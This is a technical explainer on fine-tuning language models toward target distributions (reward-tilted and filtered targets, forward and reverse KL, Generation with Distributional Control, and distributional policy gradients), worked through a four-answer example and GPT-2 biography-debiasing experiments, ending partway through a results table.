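# Fine-tuning language models to match a reward-tilted target distribution

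## Language models as probability distributions, and what tilting one means

Distribution matching fine-tunes a language model toward a target distribution, which specifies how probable each possible output should be. The more familiar alternative is reward maximization, in which a scoring function grades the model's outputs and training maximizes the average grade. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, described these as the two main paradigms for steering a pretrained model and worked out how they are related. The difference between them matters most when a prompt has several good answers.

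### A probability for every text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including a special token that ends the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities:

a(x) = a(x₁) · a(x₂ | x₁) · a(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Here a is the base model, the language model before this fine-tuning. If it gives "The" probability 0.2 as the first word, "cat" probability 0.01 after "The", and stopping probability 0.05 after "The cat", then the complete text "The cat" has probability 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0001. The next-token probabilities add up to 1 at every step, so, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes, the probabilities of all complete texts also add up to 1 (as long as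 generation always ends).

Sampling follows the same product from left to right. The model draws a first token, then each later token given those before it, until it draws the end token. One pass gives an exact sample from the model's distribution over whole texts. Given a prompt x, the model samples an answer y in the same way, with probability a(y|x). When the prompt is fixed, it is usually omitted and the answer's probability is written a(x), where x now denotes the answer.

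Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers from which the network computes its next-token probabilities. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and is written π. It starts as a copy of a. The probabilities of all texts must still sum to 1, so every fine-tuning method is in effect a rule for moving probability from some texts to others.

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers. The base model gives A probability 0.50, B 0.30, C 0.15 and D 0.05. A is wrong and the other three are correct. Real prompts have vastly more possible answers, but with four we can do the sums by hand.

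### Maximizing reward

A reward r(x) is a number assigned to a finished output x. It may come from a model trained on human ratings or from a program that checks the answer. In the example, a correct answer has a reward of 1 and A has a reward of 0. The expected reward of a policy π is the average reward over its samples, Σ π(x) r(x). For the base model, this is 0.5.

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, raises this average with the help of an identity:

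∇ E[r(x)] = E[r(x) ∇ log π(x)], with x sampled from π

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that a quantity rises fastest. The left-hand side involves a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible to compute. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so we can estimate it from a batch. In practice, the algorithm samples a text, looks up its reward, and shifts the parameters to make that text more likely, with a step proportional to the reward. Most implementations first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward, which makes the estimate less noisy without changing the expected gradient.

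Suppose the policy in the example is a table of four adjustable scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The gradient for answer i's score is then π(i) · (r(i) − average reward). At the base model, this is −0.25 for A, +0.15 for B, +0.075 for C and +0.025 for D. All three correct answers earn the same reward, but B's score rises twice as fast as C's and six times as fast as D's because the policy produces B more often. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the policy gives B a probability of about 0.88, C 0.09 and D 0.02 by the time the expected reward reaches 0.99. With further training, B's probability tends to 1. A neural network shares its parameters among all its outputs and learns from noisy samples, so it will not follow this path exactly, but from the first step it is also pushed toward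 answers that are already common.

A policy that always answers B has an expected reward of 1, the maximum, but it no longer produces C or D. Always answering D would also score 1, as would any mixture of B, C and D, so expected reward gives no basis for choosing among these policies.

Something like this happens in practice. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes models that, during reinforcement learning, come to favor a limited set of solutions over other valid ones. Their pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, falls measurably. Meta's *MaD-RL* (2026) reports experiments in which GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt, concentrated probability toward a single mode, or peak, of the distribution. In the extreme case, which Korbak and colleagues give as a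 hypothetical, a model rewarded only for avoiding toxic text ends up producing one nonsensical sequence over and over.

### Two targets for the same four answers

Distribution matching trains the policy to match a fixed target distribution p. One natural choice is the filtered target, which drops every output that fails a test and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. In the example, A's weight becomes 0, and B, C and D keep 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing these weights by their sum, the normalizing constant Z = 0.5, gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. B is still twice as likely as C and six times as likely as D, as in the base model. For a yes/no test, Z equals the base model's pass rate, as Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025).

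The tilted target reweights outputs instead of deleting them:

p(x) = a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this form the reward-tilted distribution. It is the best compromise between earning reward and staying close to the base model. The positive number β sets how strongly the reward counts. With β = 0.5, the factor for a correct answer is exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and the factor for A is exp(0) = 1. The four weights become 0.50, 2.22, 1.11 and 0.37, and Z ≈ 4.19.

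| Answer | Base model | Filtered target | Tilted target (β = 0.5) | Always-B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Expected reward | 0.50 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The tilted target still assigns the wrong answer a probability of 12%. Lowering β to 0.25 reduces this to under 2%. For a yes/no reward, the tilted target approaches the filtered target as β approaches 0. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes this limit. When β is very large, the tilted target is close to the base model.

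Z is a short sum when there are only four answers, but for a real model it runs over every possible text, and each prompt has its own Z, so it can only be estimated. The standard method is importance sampling, which uses draws from an easy-to-sample distribution q to estimate properties of one that is hard to sample. P(x) denotes the unnormalized target weight, which is p(x) before division by Z. Each draw x from q has an importance weight P(x)/q(x), and the average of these weights estimates Z. Averaging over the draws, with each counted in proportion to its weight, estimates other averages under the target, such as how often it produces C.

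If q is the base model and the target is the tilted one, half the draws are A with weight 1 and half are correct answers with weight 7.39. Their average is 4.19, the correct value of Z. If q equals the target, every weight equals Z, so the estimate has no noise. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The method fails when q never produces an output that has positive probability under the target. For example, under the filtered target, every draw from the always-B policy would have weight 0.30/1, so the estimate of Z would be 0.3 instead of 0.5 however many draws there were.

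### Two directions of mismatch

Training toward a target also requires a measure of how far away the policy is. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(p||π) = Σ p(x) log (p(x)/π(x))

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. The forward KL, KL(p||π), averages over outputs from the target p and is large when the policy π gives hardly any probability to some outputs that are likely under p. The reverse KL, KL(π||p), averages over outputs from the policy and is large when the policy produces outputs that have hardly any probability under the target.

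Against the filtered target, the base model has a forward KL of log 2 ≈ 0.69, because it gives every correct answer half the probability it should have. Its reverse KL is infinite, because it produces A and the target never does. The always-B policy has a reverse KL of log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 and an infinite forward KL, because it never produces C or D. A policy that gives B probability 0.98 and C and D 0.01 each has a forward KL of 0.96 and a reverse KL of 0.42. Kruszewski and colleagues describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, and add that covering everything often means putting some probability on poor outputs. Both KLs are zero when π = p, so the choice between them matters when the policy cannot match the target exactly.

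Now the contrast with reward maximization is easy to state. Reward maximization looks for a policy with the highest average score, and in the example infinitely many policies tie for it. Distribution matching looks for one particular policy. If the target is the filtered one, a policy with B at 0.9 has gone too far, and a matching objective will take probability away from B and give it to C and D even though all three are correct. (Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model turns reward maximization into a form of matching, as Korbak and colleagues proved.)

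In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. Its numbers were far from uniform. Training with PPO, a common reward-maximizing algorithm, taught it to produce valid numbers but left the skew in place. This follows from the gradient formula for the four-answer table. Once every output earns the same reward, r(i) minus the average is zero for all of them, so the expected gradient is zero. The researchers then trained the model to match the uniform distribution, and its KL divergence from that target fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001. The task is artificially easy, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone can draw uniform integers and train on them directly. Most targets of interest have no such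 supply of samples.

*MaD-RL* lists synthetic-data generation, fairness constraints and exploration among the practical uses that require control over the whole distribution of outputs. Ordinary tuning does not provide this control. According to the research that *Sample What You Say* (2026) reviews, instruction-tuned models collapse to one answer when a user wants a random draw, even though they can describe the requested distribution correctly.

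### Easy to score, hard to sample

Computing a finished answer's target weight, a(x) · exp(r(x)/β), takes one pass through the base model and one call to the reward function. The ratio of two answers' target probabilities is the ratio of their weights, because Z cancels. But as Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) observed in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, the formula does not provide a way to draw samples, even if Z is known. A language model generates text from left to right, and the reward can be computed only once the answer is complete.

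Suppose each of the four answers is two words long. A and D open with "Suppose", and B and C open with "Let". The base model starts with "Suppose" 55% of the time. Under the filtered target that figure should be 10%, D's share. To get the first word right, a sampler has to know that only 0.05 of the 0.55 behind "Suppose" leads to a correct answer, while everything behind "Let" does. Dai and Du give the general rule:

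p(next token | prefix) = a(next token | prefix) · ψ(prefix with that token) / ψ(prefix)

ψ is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible completions of a prefix. For the filtered target, ψ is the probability that the base model finishes correctly. At the empty prefix, ψ equals Z. The rule gives 0.55 × (0.05/0.55) / 0.5 = 0.1 for "Suppose", as required.

Blocking a token only when no correct answer can follow it makes every output correct, but the resulting distribution is far from the target. The sampler still opens with "Suppose" 55% of the time, and because A is blocked, it then has to write D. D therefore appears with probability 0.55, while its target probability is 0.10. Dai and Du describe the same error in methods that multiply the predictions of two models token by token, where renormalizing at each step changes the relative weights of whole texts. Drawing complete answers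 from the base model until one passes the test gives exact samples, but it takes 1/Z draws on average, which is two here and a million if the base model succeeds once in a million tries.

Computing ψ exactly means summing over all possible continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text ends in the word "love", where the number of texts to sum over grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, proved that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Conditioning on how a text begins is easy, since the model can start from the required opening, but even conditioning on an exact number of tokens is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of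 a logical formula. Their proof constructs a model that writes m random bits, which serve as true/false values for the formula's variables. The model then stops immediately if the formula is true and continues otherwise. Each next-token probability is quick to compute, yet the probability that the text has exactly m + 1 tokens is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ.

These results concern a fixed base model, but training a new model does not always get around them. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some distributions, the weight of a finished text is easy to compute while the next-token probabilities are NP-hard even to approximate. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no left-to-right model of practical size can match such a distribution, however much data and computation go into training it. All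 of these proofs use worst cases built from logic puzzles. Ordinary rewards on ordinary prose may be much easier to handle, and Pachet and Roy themselves note that language models often miss a requested rhyme or metre by only a syllable.

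## The target: filters, tilts and constraints on whole populations

Choosing a target and sampling from it are separate problems, and the first has a much cleaner solution. Khalifa and colleagues built Generation with Distributional Control (GDC) around this split. The user lists requirements, which determine a single target distribution before training begins. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the split also helps diagnose a disappointing model. The target may fail to capture what people want, or the policy may fail to match a good target.

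### Requirements on texts and on populations

A requirement in GDC pairs a feature φ(x), a number computed from a finished text, with the average that φ should have over the model's outputs. The main example is a version of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, that writes short biographies. Only about 7.4% of its biographies were about women. If φ is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other, its average is the share of biographies about women, and the requirement is that this average be 0.5.

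This is a distributional constraint, and no single biography can satisfy or violate it. If the required average of a yes/no feature is 1, every text must have the feature, and the requirement becomes a pointwise, or hard, constraint. For example, a user can require every biography to be about a scientist while also imposing the 50% requirement. Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) note in a plain-language account of the method that earlier control methods could only impose a property on all outputs. Here that would mean writing only about women, which replaces one bias with another.

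### The closest distribution that qualifies

Many distributions meet the 50% requirement, including one that produces just two biographies, one of a woman and one of a man, with equal probability. GDC picks the qualifying distribution p with the smallest KL(p||a), the one closest to the base model a, because the base model is the only available standard of fluent, varied text. This KL doesn't involve the policy, so it is neither the forward nor the reverse KL. If a were uniform, GDC would pick the least specific distribution with the required averages, which is the maximum entropy principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957.

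The solution always has the same form:

p(x) = a(x) · exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x)) / Z

Each feature has its own number λ. A positive λ favors texts with a high value of the feature, and a negative λ disfavors them. Two texts with the same feature values get the same factor, so their relative probability is the same as in the base model.

The case of one yes/no feature shows why. The requirement fixes the total probability of texts with the feature and of texts without it, but not how that probability is divided within each group. Changing the proportions within a group would increase the KL without helping to meet the requirement, so the closest distribution multiplies every probability in a group by the same factor. Suppose we want 80% correct answers instead of 50% in the four-answer example. B, C and D each grow by a factor of 1.6, to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, and A shrinks by a factor of 0.4,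 to 0.20. The ratio of the two factors is 4, so λ = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

For the general case, take a p of the exponential form that meets the requirements, and any other distribution c that also meets them. By the formula, log(p(x)/a(x)) is the weighted sum of the features minus log Z. Its average depends only on the averages of the features, which are the same under c as under p. Under p this average is KL(p||a), so it is KL(p||a) under c as well. It follows that

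KL(c||a) = KL(c||p) + KL(p||a)

This is the Pythagorean identity, with KL in place of squared distance and the right angle at p. Since KL(c||p) is positive unless c equals p, every other qualifying distribution is farther from the base model. For example, a policy that gives A probability 0.2 and B 0.8 also gets 80% right. Its KL from the base model is 0.60, of which 0.19 is the minimum needed to meet the requirement and 0.41 comes from dropping C and D.

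Khalifa and colleagues took the theorem from a 2004 tutorial by Csiszár and Shields. For texts of bounded length, the theorem holds whenever some distribution meets all the requirements at once. Csiszár's 1975 paper *I-Divergence Geometry of Distributions* derives uniqueness from the strict convexity of KL. If two distributions tied for closest, an equal mixture of them would also meet the requirements and would be closer than either.

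The tilted target is the case with a single feature, the reward, and λ = 1/β. With β = 0.5 the four-answer target had 88% correct answers, so it is also the closest distribution to the base model with 88% correct. A GDC user chooses the percentage and λ follows from it, whereas a user who sets β has to accept whatever percentage results. (The formula is also Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.)

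### Hard constraints and bounds

The filtered target follows from the same principle. If a yes/no feature must always hold, every distribution that meets this constraint gives probability zero to texts without the feature. The remaining texts all have φ = 1, so they all get the same factor exp(λ), which cancels when we divide by Z. The target is therefore the base model restricted to texts that have the feature.

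No finite λ produces this target, because an exponential factor is never zero. In the four-answer example, reaching 90% correct requires a factor of 9, 99% a factor of 99, and 99.9% a factor of 999. The full theorem therefore includes a term that removes every text that no qualifying distribution can produce. When Khalifa and colleagues mix hard and distributional constraints, they use a large λ instead, which closely approximates the target.

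A set of distributional constraints can also imply a hard one. In one experiment, the targets were 40% scientists, 40% artists, 10% people in business or politics and 10% athletes. These shares add up to 100%, so if each biography could count toward at most one group, the target would have to exclude everyone else, even though the four groups together made up at most 42% of the base model's output. The experiment avoids this only because a biography can match more than one group's word list.

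Constraints can be added one at a time. Projecting the base model onto the first set of constraints, and then projecting the result onto the full set, gives the same target as projecting onto the full set directly. The λ's already fitted are in general only a starting point for the new fit, although Khalifa and colleagues write that they can be reused directly. Suppose women are the subjects of 20% of the base model's biographies of scientists. If every biography must be about a scientist, weighting biographies of women by a factor of 4 makes them half of the total. Without that requirement, the factor needed is about 12.5.

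Later work applies the same idea to bounds. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets upper limits on feature averages, such as the average score from a toxicity classifier. If the base model is already within the limits, the target is the base model itself. *SoFT* (2026) sets a lower limit on the probability of each demonstrated token when a model learns from demonstrations. If the base model gives the token a probability below the limit, the target raises it to exactly the limit and reduces the probabilities of all other tokens by a common factor. For example, raising a token from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies every other token's probability by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

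### Fitting the λ's

For one yes/no feature there is an exact formula, which Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, work out as an example. If the base model's share is s and the desired share is m, then

exp(λ) = m(1 − s) / ((1 − m)s)

The factor is the desired odds divided by the base model's odds. Raising the share of women from 7.4% to 50% requires a factor of 0.926/0.074 ≈ 12.5, so λ ≈ 2.53. After normalization, each biography of a woman is about 6.8 times as likely as before, and every other biography is 0.54 times as likely. The target's KL from the base model is 0.65, compared with 2.60 for a target with only women.

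With several features, changing one λ usually shifts the other averages too, so the λ's have to be fitted together. GDC does this with self-normalized importance sampling:

1. Draw a large sample of texts from the base model and compute the features of each. The experiments used 20,000 texts.
2. For a trial set of λ's, give each text the weight exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x)). This is its importance weight P(x)/a(x), because a(x) cancels.
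3. Take the weighted average of each feature over the sample. Dividing by the total weight is the self-normalization, and it means that Z is not needed.
4. Compare these averages with the desired ones, adjust the λ's by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, and return to step 2.

The model generates the texts only once, because only their weights change from one round to the next. A sample of 20,000 biographies with the base model's proportions contains 1,480 biographies of women. These carry 18% of the total weight at λ = 1, 37% at λ = 2, and half at λ = 2.53.

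The fit can be quite loose. Khalifa and colleagues stopped fitting when the squared difference fell below 0.01, which allows an error of 0.1 for a single feature. A fit that approached 50% from below could have stopped with women making up 40% of the target distribution, where λ is about 2.12. Their trained model reached 37%, so part of its shortfall from 50% may come from the target rather than the training.

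Smith and colleagues fit the λ's by maximizing a different function, Σλμ − log(average of exp(Σλφ)), where μ stands for the desired averages. Its slope in each λ is the desired average minus the weighted average, so it peaks where the two are equal. It is also concave, so the search can't get stuck on a false peak.

Neither procedure can make up for a sample that lacks the right texts. If a feature occurs once in 10,000 texts, a sample of 20,000 contains two examples on average and none about one time in seven. With no examples, the weighted average stays at zero whatever λ is. Constraining many features causes a related problem, because a single reweighting of the sample must produce all the desired averages. Smith and colleagues simulated features that each held in half of the samples and had to be raised to 80%. With 100,000 samples, the fit usually had no solution with more than 30 features.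 When they applied the method to models that design proteins, they had 2,500 samples and had to cut the number of constraints from 99 to 15. Their alternative trains the model directly, without λ's, on a penalty for missing the desired averages plus a small KL penalty. In the simulations it removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints, but it moved the model farther from the base than necessary.

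### Whether a reward can express such a requirement

Korbak and colleagues wrote that distributional constraints cannot be defined within reward maximization, because a reward is computed for one text at a time. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes these constraints as preferences that no function of a single text can express.

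This is correct for plain maximization. Suppose every biography of a woman earns one fixed reward and every other biography earns another. The average reward is then linear in the share of biographies about women, so the best share is 100% or 0%. If the two rewards are equal, every share is optimal, including 50%. More elaborate rewards do not help, because every mixture of the top-scoring texts earns the same average reward, as with B, C and D.

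Adding a KL penalty changes the optimal policy. The policy that maximizes E[r(x)] − β·KL(π||a) is the tilted target, and if we set r(x) = βλφ(x), this is exactly the GDC target. With β = 0.1, the reward is 0.253 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other. The penalty on each text is β·log(π(x)/a(x)), which grows as the policy produces that text more often. At the 50% target, the penalty is 0.191 for a biography of a woman and −0.062 for any other, because the other biographies are now rarer than in the base model. The reward minus the penalty is 0.062 in both cases, so training does not shift the balance further.

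Smith and colleagues use this construction. They first fit the λ's, then train on the resulting reward with a KL penalty. They tested it on children's stories written by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, requiring men and women to be equally common in each profession. GDC's own training method removed about 81% of the imbalance, and the reward version did slightly better at the same distance from the base model. The version without λ's removed up to 94% but moved farther from the base model.

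So a fixed reward can produce the right population, but it does not by itself encode the requirement. A reward of 0.253 multiplies the odds of a biography being about a woman by 12.5, whatever those odds were, so a model that started at 20% women would end at 76%. To reach 50%, someone has to measure the base model and fit λ to it. The alternative is a reward that changes during training. The penalty for missing the desired average acts like such a reward, because it favors biographies of women while they are below 50%, has no effect at 50%, and disfavors them above that.

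KL-penalized training can target any distribution p that gives probability only to texts the base model a can produce. The corresponding reward is β·log(p(x)/a(x)), which is minus infinity for texts that p excludes. Korbak and colleagues also describe the form of this target as restrictive compared with an explicit choice of target, but the difference is practical, in what the user has to specify. It is much easier to ask for half the biographies to be about women than to guess that this requires a reward of 0.253.

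### What the target inherits

Reweighting cannot supply an ability that the base model lacks. The target has a(x) as a factor, so it gives no probability to a text that the base model never produces. A neural language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit is usually that good texts are too rare to find.

The target also inherits the base model's faults, and the size of the factors limits how much more common those faults can become. In the 50% target, no text becomes more than 6.8 times as likely, so a fault that affects 1% of the base model's biographies affects at most 6.8% of the target's. A filter for a rare property allows a much larger increase. The word "amusing" appears in about 6 of every 100,000 texts from GPT-2, so requiring it makes each passing text nearly 17,000 times as likely. A kind of nonsense that contains the word and appears in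 one of every million GPT-2 texts would make up 1.7% of the target.

The target also keeps the base model's proportions within each group, so if the base model's women are mostly actresses, the target's will be too. An overall average can also hide large differences between prompts. A model could produce as many women as men overall while making all the nurses women and all the lawyers men. Smith and colleagues set a separate requirement for each profession because they found that only 18% of Gemma's stories about a lawyer featured a woman. Of six professions left out of training, four became more balanced and two became less balanced. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) argue more generally that constraints on averages can create disparities across inputs or users. Their method enforces a constraint on each training example and loosens the constraints that are too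 strict. This suits safety rules or length limits, but not a 50% share, which is defined only over many texts.

Finally, a target depends on how well its features measure the intended property. Go and colleagues count a biography as female if it has more female than male pronouns, so one with no pronouns counts as not about a woman. In the GDC experiments, the word list for science includes "student", and the list for business and politics includes "king" and "queen". Biographies of students of any subject could therefore count toward a target of 40% scientists. A learned reward is a feature too, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley note that it is always a proxy for what people want, so texts it wrongly scores highly gain probability along with the good ones.

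## Distributional policy gradients: training toward a target that cannot be sampled

For a target such as "half the biographies are of women", we can compute a weight P(x) for any finished text x, but we cannot sample texts from the target. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* introduced distributional policy gradient (DPG), which trains a policy π toward such a target p using only these weights. DPG lowers the forward KL, KL(p||π), using texts sampled from another model.

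### From the forward KL to a weighted gradient

The forward KL from the target p to the policy π is Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log π(x). Only the second sum depends on the policy, so lowering the KL means raising the average log-probability that the policy gives to texts from the target. The gradient of that average is the average of ∇ log π(x) over the target. If we had samples from p, we could run ordinary supervised training on them.

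Importance sampling gets the same average from a proposal q, which can be any model that is able to produce every text in the target:

E[∇ log π(x)], with x sampled from p = (1/Z) · E[(P(x)/q(x)) · ∇ log π(x)], with x sampled from q

The constant factor 1/Z only rescales the step size, so the algorithm drops it. Each step samples a text x from q and raises its log-probability under the policy in proportion to P(x)/q(x).

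If the policy is its own proposal, the DPG update is REINFORCE with P(x)/π(x) in place of the reward. This ratio is a pseudo-reward because it changes as the policy changes. In the four-answer example with the filtered target, it starts at 1 for B, C and D and 0 for A, like the reward, so the first step of DPG is the same as the first step of REINFORCE. REINFORCE eventually reaches a policy with B at 0.88, C at 0.09 and D at 0.02. At that policy, the rewards for these three answers are still equal, but the pseudo-rewards are 0.34 for B, 1.67 for C and 2.5 for D. The gradient for each answer's score is P(i) − Z·π(i), which is −0.14 for B, +0.105 for C and +0.04 for D. DPG therefore moves probability from B back to C and D, and it stops only when the policy equals the target.

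Korbak and colleagues stress that DPG does not maximize its pseudo-reward, despite the similar formula. There is nothing to maximize, because the average of P(x)/π(x) over the policy's own samples is Σ P(x) = Z, whatever the policy is.

### When to replace the proposal

The original experiments first used the current policy as the proposal. Training converged with difficulty, probably in part because the sampling distribution changed at every step. The second version kept the proposal fixed and replaced it with the policy only when the policy predicted a set of held-out texts better. The test problem was small, with small recurrent networks generating strings of 30 random bits that had to contain a given pattern. These targets could be sampled directly, so the experiments compared DPG with supervised training on true samples. On average, DPG's cross-entropy on test strings was within 2% of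 the supervised result. With only 500 strings of training data, the final model produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the initial one.

Khalifa and colleagues had no held-out texts from their targets, so their KL-adaptive DPG estimates the distances from its own samples:

1. Set both the policy and the proposal to the base model.
2. Sample texts from the proposal, give each one the weight P(x)/q(x), and raise its log-probability under the policy in proportion.
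3. Add the average weight to a running estimate of Z.
4. After 20,480 samples, estimate KL(p||π) as −log Z + (1/Z) · E[(P(x)/q(x)) · log(P(x)/π(x))], and estimate KL(p||q) in the same way.
5. If the policy is closer to the target than the proposal is, make the policy the new proposal. Return to step 2.

When we subtract one estimate from the other, log Z and log P(x) cancel. The test then asks only whether the weighted samples are more probable, on average, under the policy than under the proposal. (As written, the algorithm tests the policy on the samples it has just trained on, which tilts the result somewhat in the policy's favor.)

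The forward KL suits this purpose because it is large when a proposal gives too little probability to part of the target. If a proposal gives answer D a probability of 0.001, about 77% of batches of 256 contain no D. When D appears, its weight is 0.05/0.001 = 50, a hundred times the average, and it dominates the update. The test can still miss this problem if D is absent from the samples.

Replacing the proposal matters most for rare features. If a required word occurs in one of every 10,000 base-model texts, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 such texts on average. Once the proposal writes the word in 1% of its texts, a batch contains about 20. Each of these texts now has a weight of about 0.01 instead of 1, so the expected update is the same but is estimated from a hundred times as many examples. Khalifa and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed proposals on three words with frequencies of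 about 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The adaptive version converged much faster, especially for rarer words. Using total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) instead of KL in the test for replacing the proposal worked about equally well.

### Filtered fine-tuning as a special case

Suppose the target is a filtered one and the proposal stays at the base model throughout. A text that passes the test has P(x) = a(x), so its weight is 1, while a text that fails has weight 0. DPG therefore trains only on the passing texts, raising their log-probability with equal weight. If we sample once and train on the texts that pass, DPG is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples. For a tilted target, the same procedure gives a dataset in which each text has weight exp(r(x)/β).

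The weights matter when the samples come from a model that has already changed. Suppose a partly trained model gives B probability 0.8 and C and D 0.1 each. Every sample passes the filter, so another round of filtering and training does not change these proportions. DPG weights the three answers by 0.375, 1.5 and 0.5, which restores the target proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Khalifa and colleagues tried filtered fine-tuning on GPT-2, requiring every text to contain the word "amazing". Generating a million texts took about 48 hours, and 4,600 of them contained the word. The researchers trained on 4,100 of these and held out 500. The loss on the held-out texts was lowest when 56% of the model's output contained "amazing". After that, the percentage rose only as the model overfitted its training texts. They took this as a hint that GPT-2 cannot fully satisfy such a constraint without moving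 far from the base model. However, 4,100 short texts is a small dataset, and more data would probably have delayed the overfitting. DPG, which draws new samples throughout training, reached 65% on the same word in experiments by Korbak and colleagues.

### Noise, and a baseline that reduces it

If a word occurs in one of every 10,000 texts, the first batch of 256 texts has about a 97% chance of not containing the word, and a first batch of 2,048 has about an 81% chance. All the weights in such a batch are zero, so the policy does not change. When a batch of 256 contains one text with the word, the average weight is 1/256, which is 39 times the correct value of 0.0001.

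A different kind of noise remains after the policy has learned the target. If the policy and the proposal both equal p, every weight is Z. The expected update is then zero, but any one batch still gives a nonzero update because DPG raises the probability of the texts in that batch.

Korbak and colleagues removed this noise with a baseline, as REINFORCE does by subtracting the average reward. The average pseudo-reward is Z, so the gradient becomes

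E[(P(x)/π(x) − Z) · ∇ log π(x)], with x sampled from π

The subtraction does not change the expected gradient. The average of ∇ log π(x) over the policy's samples is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so it is zero. Z also has an advantage over an average reward: it stays the same as the policy changes, so its estimate can pool samples from the whole of training. If the samples come from a separate proposal, the baseline needs a correction factor π(x)/q(x), and the multiplier becomes

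P(x)/q(x) − Z · π(x)/q(x) = Z · (p(x) − π(x)) / q(x)

This quantity is positive for texts the policy produces too rarely, negative for texts it produces too often, and zero everywhere once the policy matches the target. Its average absolute value, divided by Z, is twice the total variation distance between the policy and the target, so it can be used to track progress during training without extra sampling.

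In a simple case, the baseline helps more as more of the policy's texts contain the required word. Suppose the policy is its own proposal, a share s of its texts contain the word, and those texts are in the right proportions. The mean square of the multiplier is then Z²/s without the baseline and Z²(1 − s)/s with it. The baseline therefore removes a fraction s of the mean square, which is almost nothing at the start of training, half when 50% of the texts contain the word, and all of it when every text does. It doesn't help with the first batches, in which no text contains the word, but it keeps later updates from being mostly noise.

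This fits what Korbak and colleagues found for "amazing". With the baseline, the policy reached 50% after about 1 million samples at a batch size of 256 and after about 4 million at a batch size of 2,048. Without the baseline, it never reached 50% at a batch size of 256. Korbak and colleagues give the word's original frequency as one in 10,000, but it appeared in one of every 217 of the million texts that Khalifa and colleagues generated. At that rate, only 31% of first batches of 256 would contain no text with the word, so the task may have been easier than the stated frequency suggests.

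In the main comparison, with batches of 512 and ten different tasks, the gains were smaller. The baseline improved constraint satisfaction in seven tasks, never by more than four percentage points, and lowered the estimated forward KL in nine. For "amazing", satisfaction rose from 65% to 69% and the forward KL fell from 2.57 to 2.10. If the policy's only error were omitting the word from 31% of its texts, the KL would be log(1/0.69) ≈ 0.37. The remainder comes from wrong proportions among the texts that contain the word. These KL estimates are uncertain because they also use importance sampling. For example, the estimated KL between the untrained model and a target that requires every biography to be about a scientist is 0.00, which cannot be right.

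*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a proposal with DPG and compares DPG with a related loss that has the same expected gradient. The related loss adds a term that averages to zero and may reduce noise, as a baseline does. When every text in a batch is the same, this term cancels the DPG term and the model does not change, whereas DPG alone would make the repeated text more likely.

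### The biography experiments

Khalifa and colleagues used KL-adaptive DPG to train the GPT-2 biography model toward the GDC targets. One run had a single distributional constraint, and another had four. Each of four "hybrid" runs required every biography to be about one type of profession and half of them to be about women.

| Run | Feature | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
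| Four professions | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
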